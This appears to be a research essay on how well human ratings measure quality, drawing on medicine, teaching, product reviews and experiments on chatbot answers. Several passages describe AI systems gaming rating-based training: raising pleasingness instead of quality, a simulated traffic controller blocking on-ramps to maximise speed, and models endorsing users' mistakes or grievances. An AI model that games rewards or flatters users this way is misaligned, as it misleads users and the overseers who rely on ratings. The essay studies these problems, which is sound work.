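Leniency, expectations and difficulty cancel only if they add the same amount to both ratings. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that a prompt's effect is rarely that simple. A summary should be more concise than a story, so the task changes how much brevity matters. Similarly, a rater who cares twice as much about tone has a larger b, which doesn't cancel.

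Question difficulty also affects the comparison if the two responses answer different questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons and argues that they can improve annotation, because the differences in reward tend to be larger and raters judge more of the pairs correctly. However, a mediocre answer might win because its question was easy.

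Even with clean comparisons, a reward model can attribute a preference to the wrong feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses on several qualities. They generated artificial preferences weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions, and did not give the reward model either score. In the training data, the two scores had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. The reward model correctly predicted 67.8% of new choices from similar data, but only 59.7% from data where the correlation was negative.

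Experiments going back to 1971 provide evidence against the weighted sum itself. People chose one option over another but gave the rejected one a higher score on a numerical scale. If both answers came from a single R, only noise could cause this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite such reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference on the spot. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, in which case the two aren't rating the same Q.

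Ghafouri and colleagues think the usual assumptions hold reasonably well when one response is clearly better, and less well for value-laden questions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were only random noise, it would mostly average out, so a shift this large suggests that the inconsistent judgments were skewed in particular directions. But judging harm is harder than judging a bus refund, so the weighted sum probably describes ratings of everyday requests better than it describes judgments of harm.

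### From measuring quality to training on ratings

A rating can be good enough for comparing responses and still be a bad training target. In the model R = 0.8Q + 0.6P, with Q and P independent, pleasingness might take half as much effort to raise as quality. One unit of effort would then raise either quality by one unit, which adds 0.8 to the reward, or pleasingness by two units, which adds 1.2. If all the effort goes where the reward grows fastest, ratings rise through pleasingness alone and quality stays the same, even though ratings and quality had a correlation of 0.80 before training.

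For an AI model, effort is how much training has to change it. Adding a warm opening line is a small change, while getting refund rules right may require knowledge the model doesn't have. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, some of the effort will go into quality, and the outcome will be less extreme.

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. Critics of test-based pay for teachers, for example, feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some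 of the work well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the argument to AI, using the example of a robot that should fetch coffee and also avoid harming people in the break room. Rewarding the robot only for fetching coffee may make it worse at avoiding harm.

Not training a chatbot on ratings at all would be the closest equivalent to paying a worker a fixed wage. A developer can also give ratings a small weight, as Han and colleagues did with hearts.

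A correlation measured before training offers limited protection, because it describes only the behaviour that people had seen by then. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) illustrate this in *Correlated Proxies* with a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help manage the flow. When all the cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a program trained to maximise average speed made the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the earlier data contained no sign of the problem.

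Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly such training can go. If r is the correlation between the rating and quality before training, and both gains are in standard deviations, then:

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in rating − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 in the rating guarantees a gain of at least 0.5 in quality if χ² is 1, but doesn't guarantee any gain if χ² is 4. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, though they usually measure the distance differently.

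Shapira and colleagues show a more encouraging result for light training. At first, the average level of any feature changes by about β times its covariance with the reward, where β is the strength of the training and the covariance is taken over responses the model already gives. In the standardised example, quality rises by 0.8β and pleasingness by 0.6β. If the variance of pleasingness is 2 instead of 1, pleasingness rises by 1.2β, but quality still rises by 0.8β. So training on a contaminated rating can improve a model, at least for a while.

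Quality falls when its covariance with the reward is negative, which can happen on some prompts even if ratings rise with quality overall. Shapira and colleagues looked at prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of them, public reward models gave higher average scores to responses that endorsed the user's mistake than to ones that corrected it. However, training can't amplify such endorsements if the model never produces them.

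### When only some users rate

The weighted sum describes the rating a person would give if asked. Most people who see a thumbs button never click it, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 10,000 people use each of two versions of a chatbot. The first satisfies 80% of them and the second 70%. With the first version, 1% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users vote, which produces 80 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, or 67% positive. The second version is warmer, so its satisfied users vote more often, and 2% of each group votes. It gets 140 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, or 70% positive. The version that satisfies fewer people gets the higher rating, and collecting more votes wouldn't correct this if people kept voting at the same rates.

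Selection can mislead critics of ratings too. Suppose there are equal numbers of responses that are good and pleasing, good but dull, poor but pleasing, and poor and dull. Users put a heart on all except the poor, dull ones. Among the responses with hearts, all the dull ones are good, but only half the pleasing ones are. An analyst who studied only those responses would conclude that pleasing responses tend to be worse, although in the full set they are good just as often as dull ones.

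It also matters who rates which responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who like jargon and ask about niche topics, where the answers are full of it. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon in medical answers for everyone. In a simulation, half the raters cared about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. When each group judged only the type of prompt that matched its concern, reward models predicted its choices on the other type with just under 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts between the groups.

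The person who gives a thumbs rating also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes ratings favour agreement more strongly, because a user who believes something false will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. A paid annotator judging the same answers may not share the belief.

### How to test each explanation

Each of these accounts predicts something that researchers can check, provided they have a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters.

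| Problem | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Ratings follow quality more closely once raters get an answer key, better tools or more time | Ratings already follow quality closely without help |
| Contaminated | Ratings change when researchers alter the tone or polish and keep the content the same | Ratings stay the same |
| Confounded by difficulty | The correlation with quality shrinks among answers to the same question | The correlation stays about as high |
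| Selection | A random sample of users gives different ratings from those who volunteer | Both groups give similar ratings |
| Poor training target | Quality stalls or falls during training while ratings keep rising | Both keep rising |

A test for contamination covers only the feature that the researchers changed. Raters who ignore emoji may still be swayed by confident phrasing. Whether a rise in ratings counts as contamination also depends on the kind of quality at issue, since a clearer layout might raise ratings by making an answer more useful.

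Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact test of whether ratings favor agreement with users' mistakes. Researchers would pair responses that endorse a false belief with responses that correct it, then average the log-odds of raters choosing the endorsement across the pairs. Just counting which response wins more pairs can mislead. Suppose raters choose the endorsement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. The endorsement wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average log-odds are negative, so a reward model that fitted these choices exactly would give the corrections higher scores on average.

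Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing their order to check whether annotators have a stable preference to measure. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of these checks. Researchers who want to know how annotators interpret a question have to ask them, or compare how different groups answer several questions about the same thing.

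## Ratings checked against independent measures in medicine, teaching, products and repairs

Researchers in several fields have compared customers' ratings with independent measures of quality. In medicine, patients' ratings depend much more on how well doctors communicate than on whether they give the recommended treatment. When two products are compared, the one with the higher star rating is the better one only slightly more often than chance would predict. In two studies of university teaching, students gave higher ratings to teachers whose students went on to do worse.

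A classification from economics might explain this. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only by using the product. The colour of a coat is a search quality and the taste of tinned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which customers can't judge reliably even afterwards. In one of its examples, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same after the operation whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they can't tell whether they needed the surgery.

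If the classification explains how well ratings work, they should follow search and experience qualities closely and credence qualities poorly.

### Patients' ratings and medical records

Patients can tell whether a doctor listens to them, but whether the doctor ordered the right tests is mostly a credence quality, meaning one they can't readily judge even after receiving care. Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, measured both communication and technical quality for 236 people aged 65 or over who were in two American managed-care plans and at risk of declining health. The researchers used medical records and some interviews to check 13 months of care against 207 quality indicators for 22 conditions, from pneumonia to urinary incontinence. Patients who said their doctors communicated well gave their care higher overall ratings, but the technical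 quality of the care was not significantly associated with the ratings.

RAND (2006), a research organisation that took part in the study, instead emphasised in its press release that patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average but had received recommended care only 55% of the time. The gap between these averages is weak evidence against ratings, because the two scales aren't comparable. If half the patients had received 70% of the recommended care and answered 10, and the other half had received 40% and answered 8, the averages would have been the same and the ratings would have been an excellent guide.

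The lack of a significant association is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that ratings and technical quality are unrelated. A study of 236 people has nearly a 90% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.2, but it will usually miss one of 0.1, so a weak link could still exist.

Larger studies in England did find a weak link between patients' ratings and clinical quality. According to HealthDay, Llanwarne and colleagues (2013) compared a national survey of patients with the clinical scores that help determine what family practices are paid. All the correlations were positive and most were statistically significant, but weak. *Patients' Ratings of Family Physician Practices on the Internet* used ratings that patients left on a National Health Service (NHS) website. Practices with better ratings also did better on six of seven clinical indicators, but every correlation was below 0.2.

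Those website ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.48 with answers to similar questions in the national patient survey, so people who volunteer a rating online seem to have broadly similar opinions to patients who answer a survey. The survey answers were also only weakly linked to clinical quality. Who chooses to post a rating may therefore explain some of the weak link between website ratings and clinical quality, but probably not most of it.

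*Patients' own assessments of quality of primary care compared with objective records* (Rao, Clarke and colleagues, 2006), a frequently cited English study, surveyed 3,487 people aged 65 or over. It is much less informative than that sample size suggests, because it compared averages for only 18 practices. Patients' assessments of technical quality had a correlation of 0.30 with the control of high blood pressure (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.67) and −0.05 with flu vaccination (−0.50 to 0.43). These intervals are so wide that the results are compatible with a strong link or with none.

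Staff may be better judges than patients. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities*, a study of clinics in Ghana, found that technical quality correlated at 0.46 with staff's opinion of the clinic and at −0.10 with clients' opinion. Staff know more about what good care involves, which Golder and colleagues would call measurement knowledge. But staff may also know what assessors look for, so the 0.46 could partly reflect staff and assessors using the same criteria.

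The wording of the question may also matter. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared an audit of care with patients' ratings. A provider's audited quality correlated at 0.33 with how patients rated the outcome for their mental health, and at 0.21 with how satisfied they were. Only the first correlation was statistically significant. The two are too close to show that asking about outcomes works better, but the idea is worth testing on chatbots, where users may answer "Did this solve your problem?" differently from "Did you like this response?"

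### Reviews that favour patients' ratings

Some reviews found more agreement between patients' ratings and other measures of care. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found positive associations more often than no association. Patients who reported better experiences tended to follow their treatment more closely, use more preventive care and have better health. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price and colleagues, 2014) reached similar conclusions. American hospitals with more satisfied surgical patients also tend to provide better surgical care.

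These findings don't contradict the weak correlations in England, because they count how often a positive association appears, and an association can appear consistently but still be too weak to identify a good doctor. Some of the health outcomes in Doyle and colleagues' review also came from patients' own reports, and a cheerful person may rate both their health and their doctor highly. For technical quality and medical errors, the review found only "some evidence" of a positive association.

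Good communication can also improve health, because a patient who understands why they need a drug is more likely to take it. A rating that mostly reflects communication is then measuring one cause of good outcomes, so it would be wrong to treat everything in the rating besides technical quality as error.

A more recent review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It covers 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023, all of hospital or specialist care. Seven consistently found that better experience went with better safety, six found no association and 17 had mixed results. Seven of the mixed studies leaned towards an association and five leaned against one. King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. All six studies that found no association had measured overall satisfaction, which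 is a reason to prefer more specific questions, but five of the seven consistently positive studies had measured it too.

Twelve of the 30 studies measured safety culture, usually by surveying hospital staff. In one, patients gave lower ratings to hospitals where more nurses had given safety a failing grade. The nurses' grades are independent of the patients' ratings, but they are still opinions. Other studies used clinical data on events such as medication errors.

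None of the 30 studies linked worse patient experience to better safety. King and colleagues work for the Picker Institute, which promotes patient surveys, but this result is hard to dismiss. If pleasing patients usually meant less safe care, at least a few studies should have found such a link.

### Satisfaction, spending and deaths

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) studied 51,946 adults from a national American survey. They combined five of each person's answers into a satisfaction score. Four were about how often doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth was a rating of all the person's health care from 0 to 10.

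The researchers then compared the most satisfied quarter of participants with the least satisfied quarter. In the following year, the most satisfied had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, and their care cost 8.8% more. Their odds of visiting an emergency department were 8% lower, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 participants, covering an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter died at a 26% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). All these figures adjust for factors such as age, income, smoking, chronic disease and earlier use of health care.

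Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients ask for tests and treatments of little benefit, that doctors agree in order to please them, and that some of this extra care does harm. They cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain.

Illness might also explain why the most satisfied patients had a higher death rate. Sick people see doctors more often, may get more of their time, and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues note that the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health than the least satisfied. When they excluded people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the difference in death rates rose to 44%. But two people who report the same number of diseases on a questionnaire can differ greatly in how ill they are.

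The paper drew immediate criticism. *Satisfied to Death*, a letter by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), offered several methodological explanations for its finding. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014) then reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated deaths that good medical care could have prevented from deaths it couldn't, such as those from end-stage pancreatic cancer. The association was statistically significant only for the unpreventable deaths. Ron Hays, who co-wrote both this reanalysis and Chang's study, summarised the objections in a talk, *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (2015).

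In Hays's slides, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher rate of unpreventable deaths and a 23% higher rate of preventable ones. The second increase was nearly as large, but it wasn't statistically significant because only 21% of the 1,287 deaths, or about 270, were preventable. The reanalysis therefore doesn't rule out a higher risk of preventable death among satisfied patients. It found that much of the original result came from deaths that doctors could have done little to prevent, which suggests that something other than bad care was involved. That isn't certain, because unnecessary treatment could also hasten the death of someone with an incurable disease.

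Two other results in the slides count more clearly against Fenton and colleagues' explanation. More than half of the people moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year. Among those who stayed in the same quarter, the most satisfied had a death rate only 9% higher than the least satisfied, and the difference wasn't significant. When Xu and colleagues analysed the five questions separately, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time was significantly associated with deaths. One would expect this if doctors spend more time with seriously ill patients.

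So satisfaction probably doesn't raise a patient's risk of dying by anything like 26%. But even a valid measure of the quality of care can fail to predict patients' health, because health depends on so many other things. Hays also cites a 2007 study by Kahn and colleagues in which better technical quality, scored from the care that patients received, didn't significantly predict changes in their physical health.

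### Antibiotics for colds and coughs

Antibiotics provide a more direct test of whether patients reward the wrong treatment. Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. A 2018 study by Martinez and colleagues, reported by Healthcare Dive, covered 8,437 telemedicine visits for these infections. Patients gave the top rating to 91% of visits that ended with an antibiotic and 72% of those that ended without a prescription. About 66% of visits ended with an antibiotic, far more than the share of such infections that need one.

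Patients also gave top marks to 86% of visits that ended with a prescription for some other drug. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from getting a prescription at all. Patients who leave without one may feel the doctor didn't take them seriously, or they may have been less ill.

A later study, *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, looked at a company that was trying to limit antibiotics. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist* reports that, compared with no prescription, getting an antibiotic multiplied the odds of a five-star rating by 2.56, and getting another drug multiplied them by 1.55. But over 95% of all visits got five stars. If 95% of visits without a prescription got five stars, an antibiotic would raise that to 98%. A doctor who refuses unnecessary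 antibiotics would therefore lose little in ratings, although three percentage points could still make a large difference in rank at a company that ranks its doctors by stars.

Evidence from face-to-face visits is weaker still. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied adults with an acute cough in several countries, and 95% of them were satisfied with the consultation. Overall, patients who got antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who didn't. But among patients who had hoped for antibiotics, the odds of being satisfied were 61% lower for those who didn't get them. This fits Oliver's theory about expectations, and it means the same correct refusal can lose a doctor a good rating from one patient but not from another.

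Doctors in the cough study were poor at telling which patients were satisfied. They judged 93% of patients to be satisfied, and their judgments were correct for 89% of patients. Picking 93% of patients at random and calling them satisfied would also have been correct for about 89%. Doctors who prescribe to please patients may often be doing so for people who would have been satisfied anyway.

### Students' ratings of teachers

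Comparing teachers is difficult because keen students may choose particular teachers. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids this problem by using data on more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to teachers in compulsory courses. All students in a course take the same exam. Most then take more advanced compulsory courses, again with randomly assigned teachers, so Carrell and West could also see how much the first teacher helped them later.

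Students gave higher ratings to teachers who raised their scores in the current course, but those teachers' students tended to do worse in the advanced courses. Less experienced teachers were better at raising current scores, while more experienced teachers were better at preparing students for later courses. One possible explanation is that some teachers stick closely to what will be on the exam, while others spend time on understanding that helps students later. The effects were small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising current scores raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations.

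The ratings in this study reflected a real benefit that students could see by the end of the course, but they were a misleading measure of a later benefit. A university that used them to promote teachers could have left its graduates slightly less prepared.

*Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) reports a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where students were also randomly assigned to teachers. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got lower ratings. The weather on the day of the evaluation also affected ratings, which is clearly contamination because it can't change how good the course was. Ratings were more accurate in classes with more high-ability students. The researchers suggest that good teachers demand effort, which weaker students dislike more.

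Older research had been much more favourable. It used courses with many sections, each taught by a different teacher, in which all students took the same exam. In 1981 a review by Peter Cohen put the average correlation between a section's ratings and its exam results at 0.43. *Meta-Analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) re-examined these studies along with newer ones. The high correlations came mainly from studies with few sections, whose results vary most by chance and which may be less likely to be published if they find no relationship. After allowing for this, the paper found no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

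Students can misjudge how much they have learned even in a single lesson. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) reports an experiment with 149 introductory physics students at Harvard, who were randomly divided into two groups. One group heard a polished lecture while the other worked through the same material by solving problems in small groups with guidance, and they swapped for the next topic. After each class, students took a test and said how much they felt they had learned.

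Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. The researchers argue that a fluent lecture makes students think they understand, while struggling with a problem makes them notice what they don't. A chatbot that explains a proof smoothly may likewise get a better rating than one that asks the student to attempt the next step, even if the student learns less from the explanation.

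### Star ratings and product tests

Buyers' ratings of consumer products correlate only weakly with laboratory test scores, even though products should be easier to rate because buyers use them for months. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with laboratory scores from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit. The average correlation was 0.18. Within a category, the product with more stars had the better test score in about 57% of pairs.

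Part of the explanation is that many products had too few ratings for a reliable average. Expensive products and premium brands also got higher ratings than their test scores justified, so buyers may have been partly rating reputation.

A laboratory score doesn't capture all of a product's quality either. Headphone buyers may care about looks, and testers decide how much weight to give each feature. Other marketing researchers criticised the paper for treating Consumer Reports as the truth. But De Langhe and colleagues also looked at the prices of used products, which don't depend on the testers' opinion. Consumer Reports scores predicted resale prices, while star ratings didn't. Resale prices have their own biases, but this result makes it less likely that star ratings captured some important quality that the laboratory missed.

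The study casts doubt on the idea that people can judge whatever they experience. One reason may be that most buyers own only one product of each kind. They know that their vacuum cleaner picks up dust, but not whether another would have picked up more. Laboratories also test some things that most owners never experience, such as how a child's car seat performs in a crash.

Opinions of brands are slow to change as well. Mitra and Golder (2006), in *How Does Objective Quality Affect Perceived Quality?*, followed 241 products in 46 categories over 12 years. When a product's tested quality changed, customers' perceptions took about six years on average to reflect the change fully, and only about a fifth of the effect appeared in the first year. Customers noticed declines faster than improvements. The study measured opinions of brands, which people can hold without having used the latest model,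 so ratings from recent buyers would probably adjust faster.

### Repair shops

Darby and Karni were especially interested in repairs, where the same expert diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. In a 2016 experiment, Rudolf Kerschbamer and colleagues sent undercover customers to repair shops with computers they had given a fault, so they knew exactly what the repair required. Some of the customers mentioned that their insurance would cover the bill. This raised the average bill by more than 80%, mostly because shops did unnecessary work or charged for work they hadn't done. An ordinary customer would have struggled to notice either.

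In *Credence Goods Markets, Online Information and Repair Prices* (2023), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that, among such shops, those with good ratings on Yelp, a review site, charged less for the same repair, even though the ratings should in theory be nearly worthless. This held only for reviews that Yelp's software recommended as reliable. Among the reviews it filtered out, good ratings went with higher prices, perhaps because dishonest shops write some of them.

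The recommended reviews may work because a few customers discover they were overcharged, perhaps by getting a second opinion or by knowing enough about computers to recognise a fake charge. If they leave bad reviews, the shop's average falls even though most of its customers noticed nothing. Price is also easier to judge than the quality of the repair. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can help people avoid being overcharged, but much weaker evidence that ratings show which shop does the best work.

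### What this predicts for AI

The classification explains the medical evidence fairly well. Patients' ratings reflect communication, which they experience, more than treatment, which they can't judge. It explains the teaching studies only if we also consider when students give their ratings. How well a calculus course prepares students for the next one is an experience quality, but they rate the course before taking the next one. The classification fits products and repairs less well. Buyers judge quality poorly even for products they use every day, and reviewers judge repairs more accurately than expected, given that few of them can check the work.

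Most chatbot answers have qualities of more than one kind, and which kind matters most depends on the request.

| Kind of quality | Examples in a chatbot's answer | When the user can judge it | Expected link with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Length, language, format, whether it addresses the question | On reading it | Strong |
| Experience | Whether code runs, a recipe works or a phone number is right | After trying it | Strong only if the user tries it before voting |
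| Credence | Whether a diagnosis is right, a contract clause is enforceable or a summary leaves out something important | Long afterwards, or never | Weak, with manner counting for more |

The category also depends on the user. Whether a contract clause is enforceable is a credence quality for a tenant, but a property lawyer may be able to judge it on reading. The people who most need an answer are usually the least able to check it. If the Ghanaian result carries over, their ratings should match correctness much less closely than ratings from people who know the subject.

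Thumbs buttons appear as soon as the answer does, which in practice turns many experience qualities into credence qualities. A user who votes on a recipe before cooking it can't know how it tastes, just as a patient can't know whether their appendix was diseased. Developers could test this by asking some users to rate straight away and others a day later. If timing is the problem, the later ratings should be closer to independently measured quality for recipes and code, but hardly any closer for legal advice that the user hasn't yet relied on.

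Preference ratings may do better than star ratings of products, because the rater sees two answers, while a product reviewer may have used only one product. If the answers give different dates for a tax deadline, the rater learns that at least one is wrong, but has to look up the deadline to find out which. A rater who doesn't check may choose the answer that sounds more confident.

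## Experiments on what raises people's ratings of AI answers

Researchers can usually control differences in quality more easily when they study AI answers than when they compare doctors or vacuum cleaners. They can collect answers that experts have already marked right or wrong and see whether other people notice the difference. They can also produce several versions of an answer, some more confident or more flattering than others, and assign them to raters at random.

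### Whether raters notice errors

Medical advice is a hard test for user ratings, because patients often can't judge it even after following it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each AI answer. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public ten questions each, pairing each question with an answer from either GPT-3 or a doctor without saying which. The last three rows of the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

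| Participants' judgement | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants gave the accurate AI answers slightly higher scores than the inaccurate ones on all four questions. The gap in satisfaction was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate answer would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 56% of the time. De Langhe and colleagues found almost the same figure, 57%, when they compared Amazon stars with laboratory tests.

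The paper puts more emphasis on the comparison with doctors, whose answers scored no better than the inaccurate AI answers. This is weaker evidence that people can't recognise good advice, because the doctors' answers may not have been very good. Participants found them harder to understand, and one reply about taping fingers is full of typos. Six other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and their accuracy grades for GPT-3 and the doctors did not differ significantly.

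The physicians' grades, which were used to sort the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate, were probably too harsh on some of them. Three of the original graders knew which answers came from GPT-3 and marked those answers well below the doctors'. An answer also counted as inaccurate if one physician said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". Some of the answers labeled inaccurate may therefore have been fairly good, leaving participants less of a difference to notice.

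Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by using exam and trivia questions with known answers. Participants read a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, participants gave the correct answer the higher estimate in 59% or 60%, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

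The models' internal probabilities for their answers did much better, at 75% to 78%. So these probabilities contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations didn't convey it to readers.

These questions were harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. The researchers chose to include many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The result is a good guide to how people judge answers they can't check, but it probably understates how well they judge answers to everyday questions.

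In an early study of ChatGPT, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants compared its answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons, but when they preferred ChatGPT's, it was wrong 77% of the time. They therefore picked a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons. Participants attributed their mistakes partly to how thorough and well written the answers were, and they wanted a way to run code next to the answer. The percentages are rough, given 12 participants and a model from 2023, but programmers could often prevent this kind of mistake by running the code.

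Newer chatbots make fewer errors, but raters don't seem to have become much better at spotting weak answers. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers questions about abuse that involves technology, such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone. Experts judged 22 of the answers from four chatbots to be perfect. Participants rated how confident they would be in following each answer and how difficult that would be. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the perfect answers and the others. The chatbot Aimee got the best average ratings on both measures, although only two of its answers were perfect, compared with ten of GPT's.

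Because so few answers were perfect, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. An imperfect answer can also still be useful, and participants weren't rating accuracy. But a person in danger who follows clear, easy instructions that omit a necessary step could be worse off than one who finds the instructions confusing and asks for help.

### Confident wording and longer explanations

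If raters can't check an answer, they may judge it by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they were unfamiliar with it. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Paid online workers marked the errors they found, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

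The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since a good answer may strike people as more assertive. The cautious answers got the lowest ratings, which may be partly fair, because a model that writes as if it doesn't know the topic may also be less helpful. The errors that the workers missed are better evidence of contamination, because the researchers had a separate count of errors for comparison.

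In another part of the study, one group of workers marked errors in answers and a different group rated the same answers overall. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as one would expect if many raters didn't notice them.

The researchers also mixed in answers that belonged to a different question. Workers rated these obviously irrelevant answers as less factual, even though their facts were as accurate as before. The workers seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then assumed it was bad in other ways too. A developer who asks about accuracy separately may therefore get another measure of the rater's general impression.

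Length has a similar effect on people's confidence. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of an explanation and how sure it sounded. The shortest versions, about nine words long, gave only the answer and whether the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The longest typically ran 64 to 115 words. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one a higher confidence estimate 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

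This experiment measured people's belief that an answer was right, not their satisfaction with it. A longer explanation could also deserve a higher rating if it taught the reader something. But if a rating depends partly on whether the answer seems correct, an extra paragraph can raise the rating without making the answer more likely to be correct. Length and style also affect rankings built from many users' votes.

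The wording about certainty changed participants' confidence a great deal. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that the model sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong. In these cases, participants' estimates followed correctness more closely. A confident tone can therefore help people judge an answer, unless the model sounds confident even when it has no reason to be, in which case the tone misleads them.

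### Agreement with the user

People can also miss an AI's agreement with them when an expert would notice it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once in its default style, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default. But the friend persona more often endorsed the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist persona did so less often and offered other ways of seeing the situation.

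Clinically trained annotators and members of the public then looked for such endorsements. By majority vote, the public raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both trained annotators had identified. They correctly recognized 86% of the replies that contained no endorsement. They rated the personas as similarly helpful and desirable.

Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot because a developer couldn't tell from helpfulness ratings that the friend was reinforcing people's grievances. The friend didn't score higher than the therapist, which is also evidence that agreement doesn't always raise ratings. However, these raters were reading about strangers' problems, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured that agreement matters more to the person who wrote the prompt.

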